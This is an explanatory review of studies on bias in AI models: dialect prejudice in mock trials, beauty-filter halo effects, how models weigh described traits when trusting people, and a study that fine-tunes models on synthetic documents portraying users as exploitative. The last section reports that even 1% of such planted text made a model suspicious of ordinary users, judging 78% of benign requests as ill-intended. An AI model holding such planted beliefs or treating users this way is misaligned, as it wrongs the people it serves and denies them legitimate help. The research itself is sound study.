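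A model might also react badly to any unfamiliar or faulty text. To check this, Hofmann and colleagues measured stereotype strength, defined as the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus that of the other adjectives. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, it was 0.097 for AAE tweets and 0.048 for SAE tweets with randomly garbled words and letters, although the garbled tweets were much harder for the models to predict. On a separate set of stories, it was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was not significantly different from zero. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect. So part of the reaction is specific to AAE. Garbling may have had some effect because random deletions sometimes produce AAE forms, such as a sentence without "is".

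The job prompts asked for the speaker's occupation. The average score over 84 occupations was −0.046, so the models were slightly less likely overall to link a speaker of AAE with these occupations. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs most weakly linked with AAE, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most strongly linked. Jobs with stronger links to AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. In GPT-3.5 alone, the relationship was not statistically significant.

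Hofmann and colleagues then tested the models in two mock trials. In the first, the model read a prompt in which the speaker was accused of an unspecified crime and a tweet served as the defendant's statement. It then chose between "acquitted" and "convicted". In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a sentence of life and one of death. The table gives the percentage of texts that led to a conviction or a death sentence. T5 is missing from the first trial because its vocabulary lacks the words "acquitted" and "convicted".

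| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

On the matched texts alone, the models overall convicted in 67.6% of cases for AAE and 59.1% for SAE, and chose the death sentence in 27.3% of cases for AAE and 24.3% for SAE. Some model versions showed the opposite pattern. The smaller RoBERTa, for example, chose death for 24.6% of AAE texts and 28.8% of SAE texts.

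These percentages show how often a tweet shifted a model towards conviction or a death sentence, not how often the model would choose those outcomes. Hofmann and colleagues divided each outcome's probability by its probability in the same prompt without a tweet, and counted the outcome with the higher ratio. Suppose a model gives "convicted" 60% and "acquitted" 20% without a tweet, and 55% and 25% with one. The case counts as an acquittal because the tweet made acquittal more likely, even though conviction is still more probable. The gap between the dialects is therefore more informative than the rates.

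### Open statements and covert judgements

Hofmann and colleagues also asked about race explicitly, with prompts such as "A person who is black tends to be". GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", none of which is among its top five for speakers of AAE. They call the associations with explicitly named race overt stereotypes and the reactions to dialect covert stereotypes. A developer who checked only for overt stereotypes would have concluded that GPT-4 describes Black people unusually favorably.

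To test the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. They rated how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, from −2 to 2. The overt score rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The covert score went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of anything else OpenAI changed between the two models, but it shows that one score can improve greatly while the other barely changes.

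In the *Nature* version of their paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues suggest a reason. Developers know about open racism and train against it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English (AAE) and Standard American English alike. Feedback may even increase the bias. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that reward models often prefer other texts to those in AAE. They also cite estimates that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

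Making models larger did not remove the covert stereotypes either. From the smallest to the largest T5, covert stereotype strength rose from 0.005 to 0.113, while overt strength fell from 0.088 to −0.091. Covert strength also rose with size in RoBERTa but hardly changed in GPT-2 (0.087 to 0.089). The evidence that size strengthens covert stereotypes is therefore less consistent than the evidence that it doesn't remove them.

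The contrast between overt and covert stereotypes does not appear in every model. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of probe and found unfavourable overt associations with African Americans in all the models it tested. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern closer to the original when models wrote in the dialect. Their texts tended to stereotype Black people's upbringings, but in a more positive tone than texts by human writers.

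### Why facts about the crime cannot explain the gap

A tweet about a bad dream contains no information about a crime in either dialect, and the accusation is the same in both prompts. If the verdict changes, the remaining explanations are the dialect and any translation errors.

In the murder trial, the prompt already says that the defendant is guilty, so dialect can't make guilt more likely, and it doesn't make the murder any worse. Using dialect to judge the defendant therefore can't be defended as relying on statistical evidence, which curtness was in the invented training set.

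A better objection is that the models had only a tweet to judge by. A juror who had to convict or acquit on that basis would also be guessing, and might rely on the impression the tweet made. A model that did this could still ignore dialect once it had witness statements and forensic evidence. The trials show that dialect can change a verdict when there is no evidence, but not how much it would matter when there is some. Still, a fair judge with no evidence would acquit both speakers, or at least treat them alike.

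The models also could not decline to answer. OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only the five most probable next words, so the researchers adjusted GPT-4's settings to ensure that both outcomes were always among them. As a chatbot, GPT-4 might well have refused to sentence anyone over a tweet. This matters less for automated screening, since a company can build a tool that accepts only "yes" or "no".

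A further weakness is that the three prompts for each trial differ only in whether the defendant is "he", "she" or "they". For the adjectives, Hofmann and colleagues used nine prompts and found broadly similar rankings across them. The verdict results are therefore more likely than the adjective results to depend on an odd choice of words.

### Dialect prejudice in newer models

Two studies from 2026 found an effect in the same direction in newer models, though it was mostly modest, and neither repeated the trials. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the 2,019 matched pairs to test Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, and a small OpenAI model they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits and generally gave the SAE versions better ratings.

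Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets one at a time, most effects were small to moderate. Effects were 0.59 to 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. The largest effects were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which describe prose as much as character, and the prompts asked about the tweet instead of its writer. These ratings are therefore weaker evidence of prejudice about character than a model completing "a person who says this is" with "lazy".

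The gaps grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants. DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gaps further. In the earlier study, however, openly mentioning race had made the adjectives kinder. The results are compatible, because naming a dialect may not trigger whatever a model has learned about discussing race. Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this narrowed the gap on about half the traits and widened it on others.

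Abdullah and Orji tested ten models with publicly available weights on 260 sentences, each attributed to a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, AAE made negative adjectives about 17% more probable than SAE did. The effect appeared in all ten models for roommates and in nine for neighbours, but was close to zero on average for tenants. They also measured how much the adjectives' probabilities changed when the speaker merely preferred red to blue, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. AAE made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable for roommates, so some of the change does not reflect a coherent opinion of the speaker.

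Their study also included Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. Pidgin made "corrupt" 68% more probable for tenants and "foreign" 135% more probable for neighbours, while Nigerian Standard English drew fewer negative adjectives than SAE. Abdullah and Orji infer that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' identity. But a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and its Nigerian Standard English may simply have been more formal than the original tweets. The varieties hardest for the models to predict also drew the most negative adjectives. This is new evidence that unfamiliarity causes some of the penalty, despite the earlier result with garbled tweets.

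Dialect does not always count against a user. It led to almost no refusals in Haq and Saldías's experiment, so a model may readily answer a speaker of AAE and still associate the dialect with bad character.

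## Judging a person's character from a face

Many models now accept images as well as text, so an employer or a dating app can ask one about a person's photograph. People also judge character from faces, and attractive people benefit. In *What is beautiful is good* (1972), Dion, Berscheid and Walster tested whether people assume that attractive strangers have better personalities and lead better lives. College students looked at photographs of attractive and unattractive students and, according to Feingold's (1992) summary, more often attributed socially desirable traits to the attractive ones. This is a *halo effect*, in which one good quality, such as beauty, raises the ratings of unrelated qualities, such as honesty. Later work suggests that the effect is modest but widespread. *The effects of physical attractiveness on job-related outcomes*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found an average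 advantage of 0.37 standard deviations for attractive people, and professionals were as susceptible to the effect as students.

People's trust in a face also depends on which other faces they have just seen. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to evaluate the same job candidates, shown with photographs of real people. Participants who had just seen highly attractive AI-generated faces rated these candidates as less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

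### Beautified faces as matched pairs

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, tested for the halo effect in seven models with publicly available weights. They used photographs of 462 people from two research collections, all with the same clothing, a neutral expression and a uniform background. They then applied a beauty filter from a popular selfie app to each photograph, which gave them 462 matched pairs, or 924 images. Human raters found 96.1% of the people more attractive after filtering and nobody less attractive.

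The models answered questions in 91 two-option scenarios, of which 39 concerned jobs, 41 traits and 11 conditions such as wealth. Gulati and colleagues looked for the halo effect in the 33 trait scenarios that paired a clearly positive word with a negative one. For example, they asked a model for its "best estimate" of whether the person was trustworthy or untrustworthy, and told it to reply only with (a) or (b). They did not offer "cannot tell" as an option.

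Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the experimenters used four versions of each question, which varied the order of the options and of the letters in the instruction. They ran each version three times with different random seeds. The score φ for a face is the share of those 12 replies that chose the positive word:

φ(x) = (number of positive choices for face x) / 12

A face that a model labels trustworthy 9 times out of 12 scores 0.75. The experiment used just over seven million prompts.

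To compare the filtered and original faces, Gulati and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test. It ranks all 924 scores from lowest to highest and asks whether one group tends to rank above the other. With 462 faces in each group, and before a correction for tied scores, the test statistic is

H = 3D² / 925

where D is the difference between the groups' average ranks. They counted an effect as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time, which requires an H of about 6.6. A difference of only 45 places out of 924 is enough, so a significant result may reflect quite a small shift.

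The test also doesn't pair each filtered face with its original. Leaving out the pairing usually makes a test less sensitive when the paired scores are similar, so it probably didn't inflate the number of significant results.

### From "untrustworthy" to "trustworthy"

For Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the average trustworthiness score was 0.64 for the original faces and 0.78 for the filtered ones. On average, the filter raised the number of "trustworthy" replies for the same person from about 7.7 out of 12 to about 9.4. H was 120.86, far above the threshold.

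The table shows how many of the 33 scenarios had a significant halo effect in each model, along with the average scores for two traits that one might expect to be correlated. The alternative to "honest" was "sleazy".

| Model | Halo, of 33 | Trustworthy, filtered | Trustworthy, original | Honest, filtered | Honest, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 31 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Phi 3.5 | 28 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
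| DeepSeek | 28 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Molmo | 30 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2 | 28 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Pixtral | 33 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 32 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Across the seven models, attractiveness had a significant effect in 92.6% of these scenarios. That figure includes four cases in which the original faces did better, three of them in DeepSeek and one in Qwen2. Without them, the halo effect appeared in 91%. Chance alone would produce only two or three significant results among the 231 tests. Over all 91 scenarios, including jobs where looks may matter, attractiveness had an effect in 83.8%. (The paper's abstract gives higher figures, which don't match its results.)

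The filter had no significant effect on Qwen2's answers for four of the 33 pairs: honest or sleazy, focused or cheating, obedient or unruly, and calm or raging. Qwen2 already labeled nearly every original face focused and calm, so the filter could barely raise those two scores. The obedience scores were 0.64 and 0.63, so a ceiling does not explain the lack of effect there. Qwen2 labeled the filtered faces "peaceful" instead of "controversial" slightly less often than the originals.

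On average, the filter raised the trustworthiness score by 16 percentage points and the honesty score by 4. If a model had rated someone's character more highly overall, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. Instead, the size of the effect depends heavily on which words the question contrasts. "Sleazy" may be too strong for a model to apply to an ordinary face, with or without a filter. Qwen2's largest gap was for "professional" versus "amateur", at 0.72 for filtered faces and 0.36 for originals, and a polished photograph may suggest professionalism without suggesting anything about morals.

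### Gender, age and race

The filter changed all seven models' answers more for women than for men. It also widened the differences between men and women in all but Qwen2 and Pixtral. Some of these differences were already large. Averaged over both versions of the faces, Pixtral chose "doctor" over "nurse" 77% of the time for men and 21% for women.

The results for race and age were less consistent. Attractiveness tended to have a smaller effect for Asian and Black faces than for others, and a larger one for middle-aged faces than for old ones. In Phi 3.5, Molmo and Pixtral, differences between races shrank after beauty filters were applied. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the filters make the features of different racial groups more alike. They also cite evidence that filters make people look younger, which could explain why Pixtral's age differences shrank.

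These explanations undermine the claim that the paired faces differ only in attractiveness. If a filter also makes a middle-aged woman look younger, a model may be responding to her apparent age. Hamlin raised the same problem with the videos of the bouncing climber. Gulati and colleagues did not test a control edit that changed a photograph by a similar amount without making the face more attractive. The human ratings also did not establish how attractive the models would rate each face. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that such models systematically overrate facial attractiveness.

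### Changing one visible feature at a time

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, tested features of appearance separately. They generated 500 artificial faces, then used an image editor to make about 50 versions of each, every one with a single feature changed, such as hair, glasses, make-up or clothing. Six models, including the newer Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, then chose between pairs of words in 25 scenarios. The measure was again the change in how often a model picked the favourable word.

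Judgements of whether someone was stylish shifted by an average of 24 percentage points across all the edits and models, and judgements of wealth by 11. Judgements of honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness hardly shifted. Clothing had the largest effects, and worn or distressed clothes lowered ratings more than formal clothes raised them. About 15 features accounted for nearly 80% of the total effect.

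Clothes are direct evidence of whether a person dresses stylishly, weak evidence of whether they have money, and hardly evidence of honesty. A model is therefore roughly right to change its answers about style much more than its answers about honesty. But the models rated elderly and obese faces less favourably overall, even before any of the edits.

The near-zero shift in trustworthiness may differ from the large one in *Beauty and the Bias* because the experiments changed different things. A beauty filter alters a whole face in one direction, while many of the separate edits have no bearing on beauty and others make a person less attractive, so opposite effects can cancel out in the average. The studies also tested partly different models, but newer models do not explain the whole difference, because Pixtral appears in both studies and was the most reactive model in the second. Gemma 4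 generally shifted less than Gemma 3, which is some sign of improvement within that family. However, the Gemma 4 model was small, and its result may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### What a forced choice can show

A photograph of a neutral face contains no information about whether someone keeps promises or steals. The beautified pairs therefore show what models rely on when they must answer without morally relevant evidence. The courtroom experiments with dialect had the same limitation.

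A model might also answer by predicting what people would say about a face. Since human raters show the halo effect too, this prediction would favour the filtered version even if the model had no opinion of its own. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) explicitly prompts a model to approximate how society might intuitively judge a person, even if the judgement reflects a stereotype, so a stereotyped answer can be correct. The prompt in *Beauty and the Bias* is about the person, so a stereotyped answer is harder to defend there, though a model may still treat both questions alike.

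Another defence is that attractive people might be a little more trustworthy, which would make a face weak evidence of character. The experiment can't rule this out, because a model that sees one photograph at a time has no information that a filter produced it. But anyone can apply a filter in seconds, so a system that rewards good looks in photographs gives people a reason to edit them. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) describes an automated way to edit photographs of job candidates. One model picks between two versions of a photograph and explains what the rejected one lacked, and its comments guide further edits.

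Some models usually decline to judge a person from a face when they are allowed to. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models 1,505 real photographs and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. When a face could not settle the question, the options included "Cannot tell". On such questions about the person's role or status, Ovis2.5 chose a different option only 5.4% of the time, GPT-5.2 6.9%, Qwen3-VL 31.9% and Llama-3.2-Vision 99.0%. A test that forces a choice may therefore be a good guide to how Llama-3.2-Vision behaves in ordinary use but a poor one for GPT-5.2.

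Newer models were sometimes less cautious than older ones. On legal questions, such as whether a person looks more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian, Qwen2.5-VL gave the sound answer 82.8% of the time, while its successor, Qwen3-VL, did so only 45.7% of the time.

### Evidence beside the face

*FairLens* also tests how models judge people when they have better evidence than a face. Fifteen of its 21 multiple-choice questions about hiring state the relevant facts. In one, the candidate has completed the interview and met every criterion, and the model is asked whether to shortlist them. Ovis2.5, InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL each answered at least 95% of the hiring questions soundly. Even if all their mistakes were on the 15 questions with stated facts, each model would still have followed those facts at least 93% of the time.

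GPT-5.2 scored only 67.4% on the hiring questions, about 33 points short of a perfect score. Missing all six questions whose correct answer was "Cannot tell" would account for only 29 of those points, so it must have contradicted the stated facts at least occasionally. Some of these failures may be refusals, because Khazaie and colleagues counted any reply that matched none of the options as unsound.

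Small differences between groups remained even though most of the questions stated the candidate's qualifications. In hiring, Qwen2.5-VL gave an unfavourable answer for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women. In *PopResume* (2026), adding artificial profile photographs to résumés noticeably increased the direct effect of applicants' demographic attributes on their scores in 8 of 20 comparisons. The direct effect excludes any influence these attributes have through the qualifications and other contents of the résumé.

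Neither study varied attractiveness, and the facts stated in *FairLens* were all favourable and nearly decisive. Studies of people give some reason to expect that a halo effect would persist even with more information. In the meta-analysis of job-related outcomes, attractive people's advantage was no smaller in experiments that supplied a lot of job-relevant information than in those that supplied little.

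Researchers could test this by showing a model both versions of a face with a record of what the person has done. Qwen2's 14-point gap in trustworthiness provides a baseline. If the gap disappeared once the record said that the person had returned a lost wallet, the model would have been relying on looks only because it had no better information. If the gap stayed near 14 points, the model would still be weighing looks alongside conduct. The record would have to leave some room for doubt, because a proven theft might reduce both scores to zero and hide any remaining preference. A disputed accusation would be a harder test, because attractiveness could also affect how the model interprets the evidence. It might believe an attractive person's denial and doubt the same denial from a plain person.

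## Trusting people on the strength of a description

People ask AI assistants about others they know mainly from written descriptions, such as an applicant's covering letter, a babysitter's profile or an employer's reference. Unlike a photograph, a description can contain evidence of whether a person is skilled, honest or kind, but it can also contain false claims that they are.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

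Experiments on this subject borrow a model of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, the staff won't risk bringing any, because they can predict the punishment.

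Three perceived qualities make a person trustworthy in this model. *Ability* is skill in the matter at hand, so a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but not with a phone call to an important customer. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the truster for reasons other than selfish gain. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone who puts profit above everything else follows a principle, but most people would not call that integrity.

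The main example is an employee deciding how far to trust a mentor. An honourable mentor who doesn't know the company can't help much, and a kind one might even do harm by telling the wrong person about a problem. A mentor with skill and integrity but no particular attachment to the employee might use a confession of past mistakes in a way that helps the company and hurts the employee. Lacking any one of these qualities can therefore undermine trust. The hardest case is a manager who treats others badly but is devoted to one employee. That employee has good evidence of the manager's kindness but also reason to wonder how long it will last.

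Mayer and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for integrity: consistent past actions, credible reports from other people, a strong sense of justice, and a match between what someone says and does. They expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties. Evidence of benevolence towards oneself usually takes longer to gather. They also argue that some people have a greater *propensity to trust*, and will trust a stranger more before knowing anything about them.

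### Five scenarios for people and models

In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), Lerman and Dover used this model to compare five language models, including GPT-5, with about a thousand people. The five scenarios were rating a boss, lending money to a small business owner, choosing a babysitter, donating to a nonprofit's founder and relying on a trip instructor. The language models produced 43,200 simulated responses, or 1,728 per model in each scenario if the researchers divided them evenly. Each scenario had about 200 human participants.

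In the manager scenario, each person or model read about a boss. The researchers varied whether the boss came across as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, along with the boss's age, gender and religion. They then collected ratings of these three qualities and a measure of trust, so they could check whether a description changed the reader's opinion of the boss and whether that opinion predicted trust.

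Describing a boss as highly competent rather than incompetent raised the models' ratings of the boss's competence by 3.58 points and people's ratings by 1.57 points. These figures measure the descriptions' effect on ratings of competence, not on trust. The effect on the models was more than twice as large, which could be because people were more sceptical of a short description or because some of them read it carelessly. If 44% of the participants had reacted exactly as the models did and the rest had ignored the description, the average shift would also have been about 1.57 points.

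Lerman and Dover measured trust in the trip instructor as a number of days, and used a regression to estimate how that number changed when one of the three ratings rose by a point and the other two stayed the same. For GPT-5, an extra point of competence was associated with 9.20 more days, compared with 4.22 for benevolence and 4.62 for integrity. Competence therefore counted for slightly more than the other two combined. This priority is sensible because an instructor's skill directly affects whether people come home safely.

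However, the coefficients relate GPT-5's trust to its own ratings of the instructor, not to the instructor's actual qualities. If a false but charming description raised its benevolence rating by two points, the equation would still add more than eight days. A regression like this can show that a model's answers are consistent with each other even when its ratings are wrong.

In the donation scenario, the three qualities explained almost none of the variation in what people gave. Donors may still care about a founder's honesty, because differences in their income, generosity and interest in the cause can be much larger than the effect of a description. Suppose people and a model both give an honest founder $10 more on average than a dishonest one. If donations otherwise have a standard deviation of $50 for people and $5 for the model, honesty explains 1% of the variation in people's donations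 and half of the variation in the model's. The model would look much more principled despite the same $10 effect, mainly because the researchers had sampled one model repeatedly and 200 different people once each.

### Three contrasts with people

Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) announced the study's publication in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*. According to the announcement, people formed an overall impression of a person, while models scored competence, integrity and kindness almost separately and applied the scores more rigidly. The larger shift in the models' competence ratings supports the claim of rigidity, at least for the manager. Comparisons of how much variation the qualities explain support it less, for the reason just given.

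The evidence that models separate the three qualities is better. People's ratings of benevolence and integrity had correlations of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the scenario, so someone who thought a person kind usually thought them honest too. This looks like the kind of halo effect that beauty produces. A model that rates the two separately avoids a common error, since a devoted friend can still be dishonest. But if kind people are somewhat more honest on average, a kind act is some evidence of honesty, though weak.

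The third contrast is that models gave more weight than people did to explicit kindness when deciding whom to trust. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the contrast emerges only in regressions that also include competence and integrity. In the manager and trip scenarios, the simple correlation between benevolence and trust was at least as high among people as in most of the models.

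Those regressions have trouble separating kindness from honesty in the human data because the two ratings rise and fall together. When two predictors have a correlation of r, the uncertainty of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.72 between the kindness and integrity ratings makes the standard error of kindness's estimated effect about 1.4 times as large, and a correlation of 0.87 about doubles it. At 0.87, 200 people provide about as much information about the separate effect of kindness as 49 would if the ratings were uncorrelated. Both ratings also correlate with competence, which may reduce this further. The regression may therefore attribute to integrity some of the trust that kindness produced, and understate how much people respond to kindness.

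If the contrast is real, it matters because kind words are easy to write. Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as goodwill towards the particular person doing the trusting, and expect people to learn about it gradually by dealing with someone. A sentence describing a stranger as caring can't replace that experience. It might come from a reliable witness, but the stranger might also have written it.

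### Age, religion, gender and the choice of model

The demographic results are closer to a test of irrelevant cues, because every other detail about the person stayed the same. Age, religion and gender all affected the decisions of some models. Older people often received more favourable outcomes, though sometimes younger people did. Religion most clearly affected loans and donations, and gender mattered only for certain models and scenarios. Dover told Hebrew University that the models' biases could be more systematic than people's and were sometimes stronger.

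An owner's religion is not a reason to lend a business more or less money. Age is less clear-cut because an older owner may have more experience, though the description already covered competence. When one model favors older borrowers and another favors younger ones, it is harder still to argue that both are responding to evidence, unless age means something different in the two scenarios.

The models also disagreed about the same person, and some rewarded a characteristic that others penalised. Part of this disagreement probably comes from how much each model trusts people in general, which corresponds to the propensity to trust in the older theory. The paper's tables don't always refer to the same version of Gemini, Google's model, so comparisons involving it need some care.

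Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured something close to this propensity in 20 models. They used a trust game in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends x dollars and gets y back, the return ratio is

r = y / 3x

The first player breaks even at a ratio of one third. In games between people, the average ratio is 0.372, so someone who sends $10 gets back about $11.16.

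To find out what a model expects of people before it has much evidence, Yan and colleagues showed it five past transactions and asked what fraction the second player would return next time. They used its answer to generate five new random transactions, then repeated the process for 30 rounds. Because five transactions carry little information, the influence of the starting values soon faded and the answers settled around the model's own expectations. GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to the human pattern. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected people to return less than they do, and Qwen2.5-72B's expectations clustered around two different values.

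They then gave the players in GPT-4.1's game various personas, which shifted its expectations. A formula based on each persona's perceived warmth and competence predicted the shifts well. Warmth is close to benevolence, and competence to ability, so GPT-4.1 seems to use much the same dimensions as the trust theory. But psychologists also use warmth and competence to describe stereotypes of social groups, and Yan and colleagues call their formula stereotype-based. A judge can be right to consider whether a stranger is able and well-meaning, but still rely on a stereotype to decide.

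### Good judgement or a faithful reading

There is a good case for calling the models' behaviour in Lerman and Dover's scenarios principled. Unlike a beauty filter or a dialect, a babysitter's competence, honesty and kindness are morally relevant to whether someone should trust her. A model is therefore right to trust an able and honest person more than an incompetent and dishonest one. Consistency is also a virtue in a judge. Two loan applicants with the same record should receive the same answer, and a lender who decides by overall impression may not give it to them.

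Consistency is evidence that a model judges by moral principle only if the model responds consistently to morally relevant traits. A lender who always adds a thousand dollars for older applicants is also consistent. The demographic effects are therefore evidence against the view that the model judges by principle, even where they are perfectly regular.

Alternatively, the models may have been good at extracting favourable and unfavourable information from a text and converting it into a number. They learned from many references, reviews and character sketches in which praise precedes a recommendation, so the word "caring" may raise trust simply because it usually does so in writing. The models would then be using kind words as a proxy for trustworthiness, which would produce the right answer whenever the words were true.

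Lerman and Dover's scenarios don't show which of these readings is right, because the descriptions were never deceptive. The researchers write that they conveyed the qualities indirectly, though the paper does not print the wording of the high and low versions. Inferring kindness from an anecdote takes more understanding than reading the word "kind", but a reader who took every anecdote at face value would still have done well. The models also lacked the motive to look for deception that a person has when lending money or leaving a child with a stranger, because a model loses nothing if its trust is misplaced.

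### How to test for false kindness

A better experiment would separate kind words from evidence of kindness, and could start by varying who is speaking. A babysitter might write that she is patient and devoted to children, a former employer might write the same about her, or the employer might describe an evening when she stayed late to comfort a frightened child. The claim is similar in all three versions, but the evidence gets stronger. A model that weighs evidence should trust her least in the first version, while one that counts kind words might trust her more in the first version than in the third, which never calls her kind.

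To test whether a model detects a lie, the experimenter would need an honest and a dishonest version with the same kind words. Suppose the babysitter writes that she sat up for three nights in March with Ella, a little girl with pneumonia. In the honest version, Ella's parents mention in a letter that Ella was ill at home throughout March. In the dishonest version, they mention that she spent all of March with her grandparents in Spain. The parents don't criticise the babysitter in either letter, and a stay in Spain is at least as pleasant to read about as an illness, so a model can discover that the story is false only by comparing it with the parents' letter. Adding a statement that the babysitter is a fraud would make the test too easy, because the accusation is itself an unfavourable cue.

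The experimenter would ask the model how many evenings to book the babysitter for, and compare the answers across many pairs. A model that follows kind words would book her for about as many evenings in both versions. A discerning model would book her for far fewer in the second, and should also rate her as less honest and less kind, because the kind act never happened. The honest versions would show whether a model distrusted every warm babysitter.

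## A model taught that its users are exploitative

Yan and colleagues asked 20 models how much money a stranger would return. The models expected different amounts, but the experiment could not show where those expectations came from. Training text is a likely source. AI companies publish reports on how people use their assistants, including for fraud and other misuse, and later models may train on those reports. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested whether text of this kind changes how a model treats people. It defines a *social prior* as a model's generalized expectations about its users' intentions before it knows anything about a particular user.

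### Four versions of each document

Kumar and colleagues drew 1,625 scenarios from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Each scenario combined a field, a role and a task. Google's Gemma-4-31B then wrote news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about these scenarios in sets of four. The documents in a set shared the same outline, genre and names and were roughly the same length, but gave AI users different motives.

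One set of documents is about a product manager who uses an AI assistant to draft a product strategy. In the *prosocial* version, the manager wants the product to work for people with severe motor impairments. In the *self-advancing* version, the manager wants to win over the company's leaders and get ahead. In the *task-instrumental* version, the manager just wants to finish the paperwork for a project milestone. In the *antisocial* version, the manager wants to deceive executives into granting a bigger budget. Each document also presents its motive as the main reason people use AI assistants.

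Each of these sets has four matched members. Each of the four collections contains 12,358 documents and about 11 million words. For each collection, the researchers fine-tuned three separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and they repeated the work with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The training only taught the copies to predict the documents' text, so it did not reward them for suspecting or refusing a user. Below, "the antisocial model" means the Qwen3-32B copies trained on antisocial documents, and "the prosocial model" means those trained on prosocial ones.

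### What the models came to believe

In multiple-choice questions about why people use AI assistants, the original model chose the antisocial description 6.7% of the time, and the model taught that its users are exploitative chose it 97.8% of the time. The trained models' estimates of users' motives still differed after a message told them that they had just been trained on something false and should use common sense. The model taught that its users are exploitative also scored lower on a questionnaire about trusting people in general, averaging 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.0 for the original model.

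A model could give these answers by imitating its training documents without treating them as true. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They used true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations to find a direction in the original model's activations that separated the two kinds. When they applied this direction to the trained models, claims from each model's own documents fell nearer the "true" end than claims from the other three collections. Negating a model's own claims moved them back towards "false". This suggests that training did more than teach the models which answer to pick, although a measure fitted to facts about cities and translations may not capture everything that belief involves.

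A small share of antisocial text was enough to change the model's beliefs. In another experiment, the training material was 99% ordinary web text and 1% antisocial documents, about 130 of them, each repeated roughly three times. After training on this mix, the model endorsed the antisocial description 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. However, the researchers had told Gemma to make the claim about users unmistakable in every document, and a real report on misuse would rarely claim that most users are exploitative.

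### Suspicion of ordinary requests

Kumar and colleagues then gave the models benign, dual-use and malicious requests from the OpenSafeIntent benchmark, and asked whether the user's intent was positive, neutral or negative. The antisocial model judged the intent negative in 78% of the benign requests, while the original model and the other trained models did so in at most 2%. It also judged the intent negative in 99% of the dual-use requests, compared with at most 23% for the other models. All the models recognised most of the malicious requests.

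The same suspicion appeared when users asked for personal advice. One user wondered whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described the user as feeling unappreciated and wanting emotional balance, while the antisocial model described them as using the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage". Across 300 such queries, 36% of the antisocial model's descriptions of users mentioned manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage over others, compared with 8% or less for the other models.

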